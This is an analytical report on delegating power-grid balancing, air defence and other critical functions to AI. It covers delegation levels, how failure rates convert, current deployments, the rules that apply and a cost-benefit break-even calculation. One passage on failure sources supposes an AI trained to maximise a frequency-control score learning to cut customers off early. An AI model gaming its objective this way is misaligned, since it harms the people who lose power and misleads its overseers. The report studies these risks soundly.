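# Whether AI should run power grids, defence and other critical systems despite a small chance of failure

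## What is being decided, and what counts as a small failure probability?

Some tasks, such as matching the output of power stations to demand or identifying incoming missiles, have to go on without a break, and a serious mistake in them can kill many people. People already share this work with machines. As AI systems become able to do more of what people do, governments and companies have to decide how much of it to hand over, knowing that any such system will fail some of the time.

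Companies employ control-room teams to balance regional power grids. In one hypothetical version of the choice, such a company can replace its team with an AI system. In trials, the AI has kept the grid steadier than the team did, and at lower cost. The vendor admits that the AI will occasionally make a serious mistake, and puts the chance at one in a million.

NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, describes a grid as a single large machine whose generators all turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. Generators drop out daily, and if nothing made up the loss, frequency could sink until outages spread across the whole system.

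The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances Texas's separate power grid. In its manual for the real-time desk, ERCOT (2025) instructs the operator to hold frequency within 0.03 Hz of its target. The operator also checks that the dispatch software, which calculates how much each plant should produce, has reached a solution and that the solution is reasonable. If frequency stays below 59.91 Hz for ten minutes, the operator telephones the companies whose plants are producing less than instructed. After fifteen minutes, the operator cuts exports to neighbouring grids and calls on customers who have contracted to switch off. After twenty-five minutes, the operator starts cutting power to ordinary customers, without needing approval from anyone more senior.

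Balancing the grid is a *critical function*, meaning a task whose failure can cut off essential services or kill many people. The *baseline* is the current mix of people and conventional automation. It can also fail, so the fair comparison for the AI is with this control room's actual record. A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the main system fails, whether people, another controller or a written procedure. In Texas, if the dispatch software produces no new solution for 425 seconds, emergency targets for the plants take effect automatically. If the automatic control signals also stop, the operator orders one company to hold the frequency steady with its own plants.

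The control-room team is part of the baseline and also a large part of the fallback. A company that replaces the team removes both, and would have to build a new fallback. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires a fallback even under full AI control, with people able to step in at a lower level of automation after a fault.

### Four levels of delegation

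The *delegation level* is how much the AI decides: it can advise the team, act after approval, act unless stopped, or replace the team and act alone.

Advice is the most limited of these roles. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that give grid operators forecasts and recommendations, and the operators do everything that follows. In air defence, the equivalent software labels a radar object as an aircraft or a missile, and the crew considers that label alongside other information and decides what to do.

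An AI that acts after approval prepares an action and waits for a person to authorise it. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) monitors a live grid for breached limits and failed lines, and offers the operator several ways to switch the grid's connections. The operator confirms one and the software carries it out. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system works similarly in semi-automatic mode, where it does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. Hawley (2017) describes this mode in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of involvement with Patriot as an engineering psychologist.

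In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator halts it. This is the third level, and the Texas dispatch software already operates at it, although that software is not an AI in the sense that matters here. It sends targets to the plants while the operator watches. If the operator sees that bad input data have produced an absurd result, they can block the targets by switching to the emergency ones.

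At the top level, nobody can step in. Under-frequency relays, switches that disconnect customers when frequency falls to a set value, can act within fractions of a second. Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s, came close to this level. Hawley writes that once the system was authorised to engage, the computer fought the air battle.

Some weapons now in service are hard to assign to just one of the two upper levels. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Patriot and the Navy's Phalanx and Aegis systems can pick out a target and fire at it without anyone triggering the individual shot, if certain preset conditions hold. Whether the crew could stop such a shot depends on how many seconds they have and how well they understand what the system is doing. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which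 is any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This definition does not separate the two levels, because it covers weapons that a supervisor could stop as well as those that nobody could.

Four levels are enough for the decision here, though other scales have more. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten for remotely operated undersea equipment, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five, and at the highest the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

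The level of autonomy depends on the arrangement in which the software is used, so the same software can operate at different levels. The 2023 grid assistant, for example, uses an agent that its developers first trained for fully autonomous control and then placed behind an approval step. The relevant failure probability is therefore that of the whole arrangement. Bad advice does no damage until somebody follows it, but at the top level only the grid's physical reserves protect customers from a bad action.

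### Fixed rules, narrow AI and general-purpose agents

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This definition covers both relays and large AI models, but this decision requires distinguishing between them.

In conventional automation, an engineer writes the rule. For example, certain large customers in Texas have relays set to disconnect them at 59.70 Hz. Anyone can read that number, and a technician can test the relay by feeding it a falling frequency. *Narrow AI* is a system that engineers train for one task, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity. Training fits its rule to past data, and its behaviour on data unlike the past is harder to predict. The damage it can do is limited, though, because a forecast cannot open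 a circuit breaker unless somebody connects the two.

A *general-purpose agent* is a system built on a large AI model that plans and takes actions across many kinds of task. It is the natural candidate for the whole desk because the work is so varied. The operator reads displays, telephones companies, keeps a log and judges whether a computed answer makes sense. ERCOT lets the operator reorder, skip and add steps in the manual. An agent with that much freedom can fail in many more ways than a relay can, and no short list of inputs would test them all.

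The kind of technology and the delegation level are separate choices. A relay with one fixed rule acts alone, while a very capable agent may only advise. This distinction weakens the argument that AI can be allowed to act alone because machines already cut off customers without human approval. Those machines follow a rule that engineers can inspect, so the precedent does not cover a system whose rule nobody can read.

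### Where failures come from

*Random faults* occur when a component breaks, such as when a frequency meter drifts or a memory chip corrupts a number. They mostly affect one device at a time, so a spare is a good defence. For example, when a frequency reading looks wrong, the Texas grid operator switches to another source.

*Design faults*, by contrast, recur whenever the same input appears, so a second copy of the same software makes the same mistake. Patriot's automatic mode shows how such a fault can arise without anyone writing a faulty line of code. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its firing logic came from Safeguard, which was meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where little else is flying. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot handle unusual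 or ambiguous situations reliably. In an AI, the trained model takes the place of the firing logic, and it becomes unreliable when conditions move away from those of its training.

In an attack, someone chooses the input. Suppose an AI fails in one in a billion of the situations that a grid ordinarily produces. An attacker who can find and reproduce one of those situations doesn't have to wait for it to arise by chance, so the low average failure rate gives no protection against such an attack.

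The last source is *pursuit of an unintended goal*, in which the system works well at something other than what its owners wanted. The Texas operator tries to keep a measure of frequency control, CPS1, above 100. If a developer trained an AI to push that score as high as possible, the AI might learn to disconnect customers early and often, because doing so quickly raises a low frequency. Every component would be working and the score would be excellent. An agent that can plan many steps ahead has more ways to reach such a goal, including ways its developers never considered.

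Only random faults have anything like a natural rate. How often a design fault causes harm depends on how often its trigger occurs, which can change with the weather or with a new type of power plant. Attacks depend on the attacker's skill and motives. An AI with an unintended goal may do no harm for years, then do harm every day once conditions allow it.

### Converting one failure rate into another

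The vendor's "one in a million" does not yet have a unit. It could mean one failure per million decisions, per million hours or per million years, and these are very different levels of risk.

Call the chance of a harmful failure in a single decision *p*. The chance that the decision does no harm is 1 − *p*. If decisions fail independently of each other, the chance that *n* of them in a row do no harm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one harmful failure is whatever remains:

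1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), and when *np* is also small, it is close to *np*.

Grids are demanding because they require so many decisions. In Texas the control system can signal generators to raise or lower their output every four seconds, according to ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*. An AI that took over those signals would make 900 decisions an hour, or about 7.9 million a year. The following shows what each possible meaning of a small failure probability would imply for such a system.

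| Failure probability as stated | Chance of at least one harmful failure in a year | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per million decisions | 99.96% | 46 days |
| One per billion decisions | 0.8% | 127 years |
| One per million hours | 0.9% | 114 years |
| One per million years | 0.0001% | 1 million years |

At one harmful failure per million decisions, a failure within the year is almost certain. At one per billion, the chance is about 0.8%. A company that would accept a yearly chance of one in ten thousand needs an AI that fails harmfully no more than once in about 79 billion decisions. Safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors set their limits per flight hour or per year, so a per-decision figure must be converted before it can be compared with them.

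*p* counts only harmful errors. If it counted every imperfect signal, the table would make the AI look far more dangerous than it is. A wrong signal lasting four seconds will seldom hurt anybody, because the generators' speed controls oppose the change and the next signal can correct it.

The assumption of independence can also mislead. Two decisions made four seconds apart concern almost the same grid conditions, so a design fault that spoils one will probably spoil the next. Suppose that bad decisions still average one per million but come in unbroken hour-long runs of 900. A run would occur about once in 114 years, and the chance of any bad decision in a given year would drop from near certainty to about 0.9%. But each run would mean an hour of wrong signals, which could black out a region. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, even though the damage differs enormously.

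Air defence follows the opposite pattern, which an American general described to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven ballistic-missile engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were attacks on friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18% per engagement. Dividing the same two errors by all the hours that crews spent on watch would give a tiny hourly rate. Both figures would be correct, but the rate per engagement is the one that matters to a pilot about to fly past a Patriot battery that is preparing to fire.

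### Three unknowns

*Expected loss* is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose the present control room has a 2% chance of causing a major blackout in any year, and the AI has a 0.8% chance. If the blackouts are equally bad, the AI is the better choice. If the AI's blackouts do three times the damage, its expected loss is higher (0.8 × 3 = 2.4, against 2). These figures are invented, and a real grid company would have trouble estimating the real ones accurately.

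The AI's true failure probability would be unknown. The vendor estimates it from trials, and a system that fails on average once in 127 years will almost certainly get through a year of trials without a failure, as will many systems that fail ten times as often.

The company also wouldn't know whether failures would happen at the same time. Connected grids supply each other with power when one loses a generator, which is a large part of why companies connected them. If neighbouring grids run the same AI and it fails in all of them at once, none will have power to spare, and each failure will do more damage.

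Refusing the AI also has a downside, which is easily overlooked. A company that turns it down keeps the 2%. The downside can be greater in air defence, because a ballistic missile may arrive before people can decide whether to shoot. After Patriot's second mistaken shot in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, which Hawley says was often impractical in the time a ballistic missile allows. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

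## How much control do AI systems have today, and what do the rules allow?

In power grids and air traffic control, trained AI models mostly give advice. The machines that act there without approval, such as under-frequency relays, usually follow rules that engineers wrote. Some weapons have more autonomy and can choose and attack a target without anyone approving the shot, but most of those also run on fixed rules.

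### Power grids

A November 2024 NERC white paper, which included an industry survey, described AI as already in use in real-time grid operations and left the final input to the human operator. Six months earlier, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) had written in *eGridGPT* that technology to help operators make decisions was not yet advanced enough for control rooms. These accounts can both be true, because software was already forecasting what the grid would do next, while operators relied on experience, memory and their monitoring screens to decide how to respond.

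ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, runs forecasting tools of this kind. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and another predicts the demand of large customers who can change their consumption quickly. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and up to a week in hourly steps, and they update every hour. The software averages estimates from seven machine-learning models. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a separate deep-learning model.

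A bad forecast can leave the operator with too few power plants ready, for example if the software predicts full batteries on a hot evening and they turn out to be nearly empty.

ERCOT is also developing an AI tool that would check conventional automation for errors. Staff who review electricity prices found that most abnormal prices came from wrong data going into the dispatch software. The present checks use fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool would compare the input data with the resulting prices and look for the cause of anything odd. It might make the existing automation safer without taking over any decisions.

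Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are only a possibility at ERCOT. ERCOT suggests that they could recommend actions in an emergency, including cutting power to customers. But it warns that they are less reliable in critical applications because their outputs are probabilistic and they can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Some of the obstacles to using AI at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, have little to do with how likely it is to fail. Much of ERCOT's data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. Cybersecurity standards limit its use of cloud computing, where companies usually run large models. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of thirteen states, had a similar experience. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five needs that a company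 must meet before it can deploy and sustain AI, and concludes that the benefits will take time. Better data and more training would remove several of these obstacles without making any model safer, so the low level of delegation today is weak evidence that it will stay low.

Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, trained a model to predict which points on a small test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. The model was right about 38 of the 45 points (84%), but it missed five of the 21 that were actually at risk, or almost one in four. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety because an operator needs to know how many dangerous cases the model misses. Dziho built the model for teaching, from a single snapshot of the network, so its results are weak evidence about commercial tools.

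Choi and colleagues, most of them at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, designed eGridGPT to move from forecasts to advice about decisions. The software, built around a large language model, would look up the relevant procedures, suggest an action, test it on a simulated copy of the grid and then make a recommendation. Part of the case for it is how much an operator has to know. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, and regional and company manuals add thousands more.

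A person makes the final decision in this design, because the software cannot carry out its own suggestions and nobody can hold it legally accountable. The preliminary test covered much less than the system is meant to do. The model matched equipment names between the real-time and planning databases, and a simulation using the matched data came close to the original. This showed that the model can do useful clerical work, but not whether the system would give good advice during an emergency.

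### From pilot to daily use in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has gone further with language models. Its project deals with requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. Staff have to check each request, because a wrong entry can mislead control room operators about which equipment will be available.

In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO describe a tool that looks for anomalies in new requests and recommends next steps. It retrieves past requests and operating procedures before answering a question, so staff can compare the answer with its sources. Such retrieval makes invented answers less likely but cannot rule them out. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that the tool's suggestions will remain advisory.

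CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* calls the project a pilot. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators tested each of the four AI agents separately to find errors before combining them. By 2026 the supplier, OATI, was describing the system as live in production. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the system analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time.

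The accounts cover different dates, so a pilot may have become a working system. But Khuhro is an executive at OATI and has an interest in presenting the project as a success. A CAISO engineer did present the work at the conference Khuhro describes, which gives the claim some support from the customer's side.

Some of the agents start without a human request, and Khuhro calls them autonomous. But they have no authority over the grid, because a reviewer decides what to do with each maintenance request. The system is therefore an adviser on the scale of delegation used here.

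Khuhro gives figures for speed but none for missed errors. When someone at the conference asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing its results with those of established methods and keeping people as a second check. People can catch these events only if they also review requests the software has not flagged, instead of spending all the time it saves on the flagged ones.

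### AI that acts at the edges of the grid

Some AI outside the control room already acts on its own. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and software that moves electricity use to cheaper hours, for instance by running a washing machine in the evening. A mistake in one building has very little effect, but the same mistake in thousands of buildings could shift demand enough for grid operators to notice, even though nobody had decided to put an AI in charge of the grid.

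Data centres can let software decide how to cut their power use, within limits that people approve in advance. In Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a manager at Emerald AI explains that when a utility asks a data centre to reduce demand, the company's software converts the request into targets for computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The utility and the data centre agree beforehand on how large the cut may be, how long it may last and how much notice the utility must give. How much protection this gives depends on how strict the limits are.

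Nobody has a full list of where AI is operating. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for managing them. Utility Dive reports that the known uses include predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines, but the commission found that the extent of AI in the utilities' operations "remains unclear". The commission's definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a simple count of systems would treat a drone-image classifier the same as a program that can open a circuit breaker. The filings will be most useful if they also give each system's delegation level.

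Public announcements can be just as vague. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, told reporters in September 2026 that it would use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously. It said people would remain accountable, but declined to say which processes it meant. The projects it did describe involved weather, demand and financial forecasts, which are not evidence that an agent controls any part of its grid.

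The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). So far, no example from these operators shows a general-purpose agent running a balancing desk by itself, which is what the hypothetical vendor proposes.

### Air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recently introduced an AI system called SMART to help manage air traffic, and was already expanding its use in November 2026. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports the transportation secretary saying that SMART gives recommendations to controllers and is not connected to the main systems they use to follow aircraft, which are STARS around airports and ERAM on the routes between them. The secretary had been asked whether SMART caused that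 day's halt to departures, which officials blamed on old telecommunications equipment.

This separation limits what a fault in SMART can do directly, since the software cannot change the radar picture on a controller's screen. But a planning tool can influence many flights at once. If it wrongly predicts that a stretch of airspace will be quiet, planners may send too many aircraft there, leaving controllers to deal with the crowding. Advice about traffic hours ahead does leave time to notice a mistake, which a controller may not have when two aircraft are minutes apart.

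### Weapons that choose their own targets

Some defensive systems can fire without a person approving each shot, but their task can be narrow. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, protects a ship from incoming missiles at close range. Its computer looks for fast objects heading towards the ship, and the crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic.

Israel's Harpy has similar autonomy, but it is an attack weapon. It flies over an area searching for enemy radar signals and dives onto a radar whose signal matches its stored list. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but nobody approves the particular radar. Both weapons rely on signals that an engineer can describe in advance. Recognising a soldier or a civilian vehicle is much harder, because appearance is a poor guide to whether someone is a lawful target.

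Weapons use trained AI models mainly to interpret camera images. Some drones in Ukraine can lock onto a target that the pilot has picked from the video, then steer themselves to it through the last part of the flight if jamming cuts the radio link. The American Maven Smart System works at an earlier stage, marking possible targets in images and other data for people to review before anyone fires.

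Evidence that a trained model has both chosen and attacked a person is harder to find. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons that could attack without a data link to an operator, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. The panel did not show that a drone had selected a human target by itself. Outsiders may never be able to tell in such cases, because the same drone can fly with or without a pilot's control, and the wreckage may not show which mode it was in.

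### What the rules require

No major rule on AI in these fields sets a maximum failure probability. The rules mostly cover what companies and armed forces must do before and during use, and their legal force varies widely.

| Rule | Legal force | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's reliability standards | Binding on US grid operators | A yearly average for frequency control, but no limit on AI failures |
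| New York's 2026 order on utilities' AI | Binding on utilities in the state | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding, with duties for critical infrastructure due in December 2027 | None; developers must declare accuracy |
| Joint guidance on AI in industrial control, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners | Voluntary | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Binding within the US military | None |
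| Statements on human control of nuclear weapons | Political commitments | None |

NERC's standards already require grid operators to staff the real-time desk with people who hold a NERC certificate. The hypothetical company could let an AI do most of the work, but it could not replace the whole team unless the rule changed.

The standards also require the CPS1 score to average at least 100 over twelve months, whether people or software do the balancing. A yearly average is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, however, because an AI could keep frequency very steady for months, cause a blackout one afternoon and still finish the year with an acceptable score.

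The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. The developer must identify the risks, reduce them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The system must keep logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to override or stop it. The oversight requirement would be hard to meet with an AI that acts alone.

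The Act is unclear about whether it covers an AI that balances a grid. One of its articles defines a safety component broadly enough to include any component whose failure endangers people. But an explanatory passage in the text adopted in 2024 describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitors as an example. Because a grid cannot function without balancing, a company could use that passage to argue that its balancing AI falls outside the category, even though a failure would do far more damage than a faulty monitor. The article's broader definition carries more legal weight, and a regulator would have good reason to prefer it.

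Even for the companies it covers, the Act sets no numerical target for accuracy. Developers must reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions. For critical infrastructure, they also assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But two developers could declare very different failure rates and both comply, if each could defend its figure as appropriate.

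In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise companies to consider whether they need AI for the task, keep people able to intervene, and make sure the equipment can fall back to a safe state. This advice is not legally binding, but after an accident a court or regulator could use it to judge what a careful company would have done.

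### Rules for weapons

The EU AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon may satisfy the wording without seeing the individual target.

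Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive also requires realistic testing and a design that minimises the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It does not specify how low that probability must be.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers crew-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and Phalanx fits this description. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons. The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and faster adoption is now a goal of its AI strategy.

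Governments have made stronger statements about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. None of these statements is a treaty, and no inspector checks whether the governments keep to them.

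The difference in wording matters when AI is used to identify incoming missiles. Under the American–Chinese formula, an AI could produce the warning and a president could make a decision based on it within minutes. A false alarm could therefore determine the outcome even though a human made the decision. The three Western governments' promise also covers the information that leads to a decision, so it protects better against that kind of error, but it does not define how much a person has to check.

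The nearest thing to a global negotiation on other weapons takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its member states instructed a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Any new protocol would bind only the states that join it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on the subject, but its resolutions are not binding.

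The existing laws of war bind armed forces whatever technology they use. Armed forces may not target civilians or launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander therefore has to know roughly how a weapon will behave where it will operate. The law sets no error rate above which using a weapon becomes illegal, so commanders and their lawyers must judge each case.

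## When do the benefits of deployment outweigh the expected losses?

No law sets how often a grid company's AI may fail, so the company has to judge how much risk the benefits would justify. The simplest way is to compare the average yearly savings from the AI with the average yearly damage it would add.

Call the yearly benefit B and the damage from one disastrous failure L. The chance of such a failure in a year is p_AI if the AI runs the desk, and p_baseline if the present team and its software go on running it. The company should deploy the AI if

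B > (p_AI − p_baseline) × L

The part in brackets is the extra chance of a disaster, and multiplying it by L gives the extra expected loss in dollars. The highest failure probability worth accepting is therefore p_baseline + B/L. If the AI fails less often than the team, the bracket is negative and the AI passes even if it saves no money.

The rule assumes that a failure does the same damage with or without AI in control. If a company would take longer to restore power after dismissing its control-room team, the right-hand side becomes p_AI × L_AI − p_baseline × L_baseline.

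Some people in the industry reject this kind of comparison. An opinion article on Energy Central, a website for utility staff, imagines an AI agent that can switch off a power line in an emergency. It argues that nobody could be completely sure the agent would never invent an emergency, and that "the grid needs 100% certainty". But the present control room doesn't offer certainty either, so that standard can't help anyone choose between the two. The article raises a stronger objection when it asks how anyone could work out beforehand whether an agent is likely to invent an emergency. Of the four terms in the rule, p_AI is the hardest to estimate.

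### What a very large blackout would cost

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a blackout would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The damage works out at $1,000 per person, or $143 a day.

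One way to check this is to multiply the electricity customers don't receive by the cost to them of each missing unit. Americans use roughly 12 megawatt-hours (MWh) each per year, including business use, so 100 million people would miss about 23 million MWh in a week. At $10,000 per MWh, the loss would be $230 billion. GovAI's scenario implies a cost closer to $4,300 per MWh. The right figure is uncertain for a blackout this long because people adapt to some of the disruption, while other problems, such as hospitals running out of generator fuel, get worse.

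Another way to estimate losses is to scale up a past disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does this for one of its scenarios by calculating what a storm like Hurricane Maria would cost if it hit the whole United States. Maria left Puerto Rico without electricity for months and did $90 billion of damage, or 87% of the territory's yearly economic output. The national estimate would be too high for a blackout without a storm because it includes the cost of wrecked buildings.

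Lloyd's, the London insurance market, produced a higher estimate in 2015. According to Fortune (2015), its scenario was a cyberattack that cut off power to 93 million people across 15 states, including people in New York City and Washington. Lloyd's estimated that this would cost the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. It treated the attack as a one-in-200 risk but said it was not necessarily likely.

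Estimates of L for roughly the same number of people therefore differ tenfold. They also cover only economic damage, not deaths. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so if a week-long blackout killed 5,000 people, counting those deaths would raise L from $100 billion to $165 billion.

### How often the present arrangement fails

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off. The alarm software in the local utility's control room had stopped working, and the operators didn't know. The outages spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them for less than two days. Estimates of the damage range from $4 billion to $10 billion, or $80 to $200 per person, which fits GovAI's daily figure fairly well. The blackout also shows that the baseline already includes software that can fail unnoticed.

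Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. During the previous half hour, operators had acted to reduce unusual swings in the grid, and some of their measures also tended to raise its voltage. When the voltage rose too high, power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed it higher still, and the whole system collapsed in under half a minute. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, most of whom had power back by the next morning. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the country's loss at about €1.6 billion.

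Neither blackout cost anywhere near $100 billion, but one in Texas may have. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells, and more than four million homes and businesses lost electricity, many of them for days. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the storm's total cost at $80 billion to $130 billion, including damage such as burst pipes. Operators deliberately cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. An AI running the grid would have faced the same shortage. A disaster that is equally likely under both arrangements adds the same amount to p_AI and p_baseline and cancels out, so the company should count only disasters whose likelihood its choice could change.

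The same caution applies to recent warnings about American grids. In *Winter Storm Fern Lessons*, Robb (2026), head of the reliability body NERC, told Congress that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses face problems supplying enough power over the next decade. He called Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, a near miss. Ice on local lines cut off about a million people, and grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, but the main grid held and no operator had to disconnect customers. This was partly luck, since the storm was less cold than forecast and schools and businesses that had closed used less power.

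Robb gives no yearly probability of a blackout. Most of the danger he describes comes from demand growing faster than supply. A better balancing system cannot add generating capacity, but it could use existing plants more effectively, for instance by keeping batteries charged for the hours when supply is shortest. So the growing risk of blackouts without AI strengthens the case for it only to the extent that better control would prevent them.

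This leaves p_baseline poorly known. One blackout on the scale of 2003's in the 23 years since then would suggest a probability of about 4% a year for a loss of up to $10 billion. There are no recorded $100 billion failures of control from which to make a similar estimate. A probability of 0.1% a year means one failure every thousand years on average, and large power grids have existed for little more than a century, which is too short a time to measure such a low rate.

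### What AI would save

The best figures for B come from *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), which used an open-source model of the power system to simulate one very cold week in Europe. According to RAND's summary, software that trimmed heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Software that moved electricity use to cheaper hours improved reserves and smoothed out sudden jumps in demand, but hardly changed prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

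Applying a 10% saving from one cold week to the whole year would overstate B if the AI saves less in other weeks. Suppose customers on a grid pay $10 billion a year for electricity. Saving 10% all year would be worth $1 billion. If the AI saved 10% only in one week, and electricity that week cost five times the usual amount, B would be about $100 million, a tenth as much.

Where the savings occur matters more. Van Soest and colleagues found good evidence of savings from AI on the customers' side of the electricity meter and none on the utility's side, though they warn that their method may have missed it. The balancing desk is on the utility's side, so a company could collect most of the measured benefit by controlling customers' thermostats without changing its control room.

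B should therefore be the extra benefit of the step the company is considering. Suppose an AI that only advises the team would save $900 million a year, and one that acts alone would save $1 billion. Moving from advising to acting alone gains $100 million a year. If L is $100 billion, that justifies an extra failure probability of only 0.1% a year. A vendor that compares its fully autonomous system with a control room that has no AI will make the final step look ten times as valuable as it is.

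The comparison can also count a benefit twice. Larger reserves make a blackout less likely, so their safety value is already included in a lower p_AI. The same is true of reliability, which CSIS's *AI for the Grid* lists as an expected benefit alongside efficiency and room for growing demand.

Savings in a trial may also shrink as more companies adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated a grid in which companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers take turns changing how much they produce or use. They measured the grid's performance as the sum of everyone's gains and losses. In one version, AI gave some companies more options. The grid worked well until many companies had the AI, then its performance gradually fell and didn't recover.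 Until then, companies without AI had been reducing the effect of the others' poor decisions.

The problem did not appear when AI only made decisions faster or more reliable. Tapia and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and tied to one algorithm, so it cannot predict what would happen on a real grid. It still gives reason to doubt that the tenth company to adopt AI will gain as much as the first.

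### Thirty years at the break-even point

Suppose, generously, that the benefit B is $1 billion a year, the loss from a failure L is $100 billion, and the baseline probability of failure is 0.1% a year. B/L is 1%, so under the rule, an AI could have a failure probability of up to 1.1% a year, eleven times the baseline.

At the break-even point, the chance of at least one disaster over 30 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.011)^30, or about 28%, with the AI and about 3% with the present team. The two options are equally good under the rule, because the AI would save $30 billion over those 30 years and add $30 billion in expected losses.

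The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these cases with the same baseline show.

| Yearly benefit | Loss from one failure | Highest acceptable failure probability per year | Chance of disaster in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 1.1% | 28% |
| $1 billion | $243 billion | 0.5% | 14% |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% | 6% |
| $100 million | $100 billion | 0.2% | 6% |

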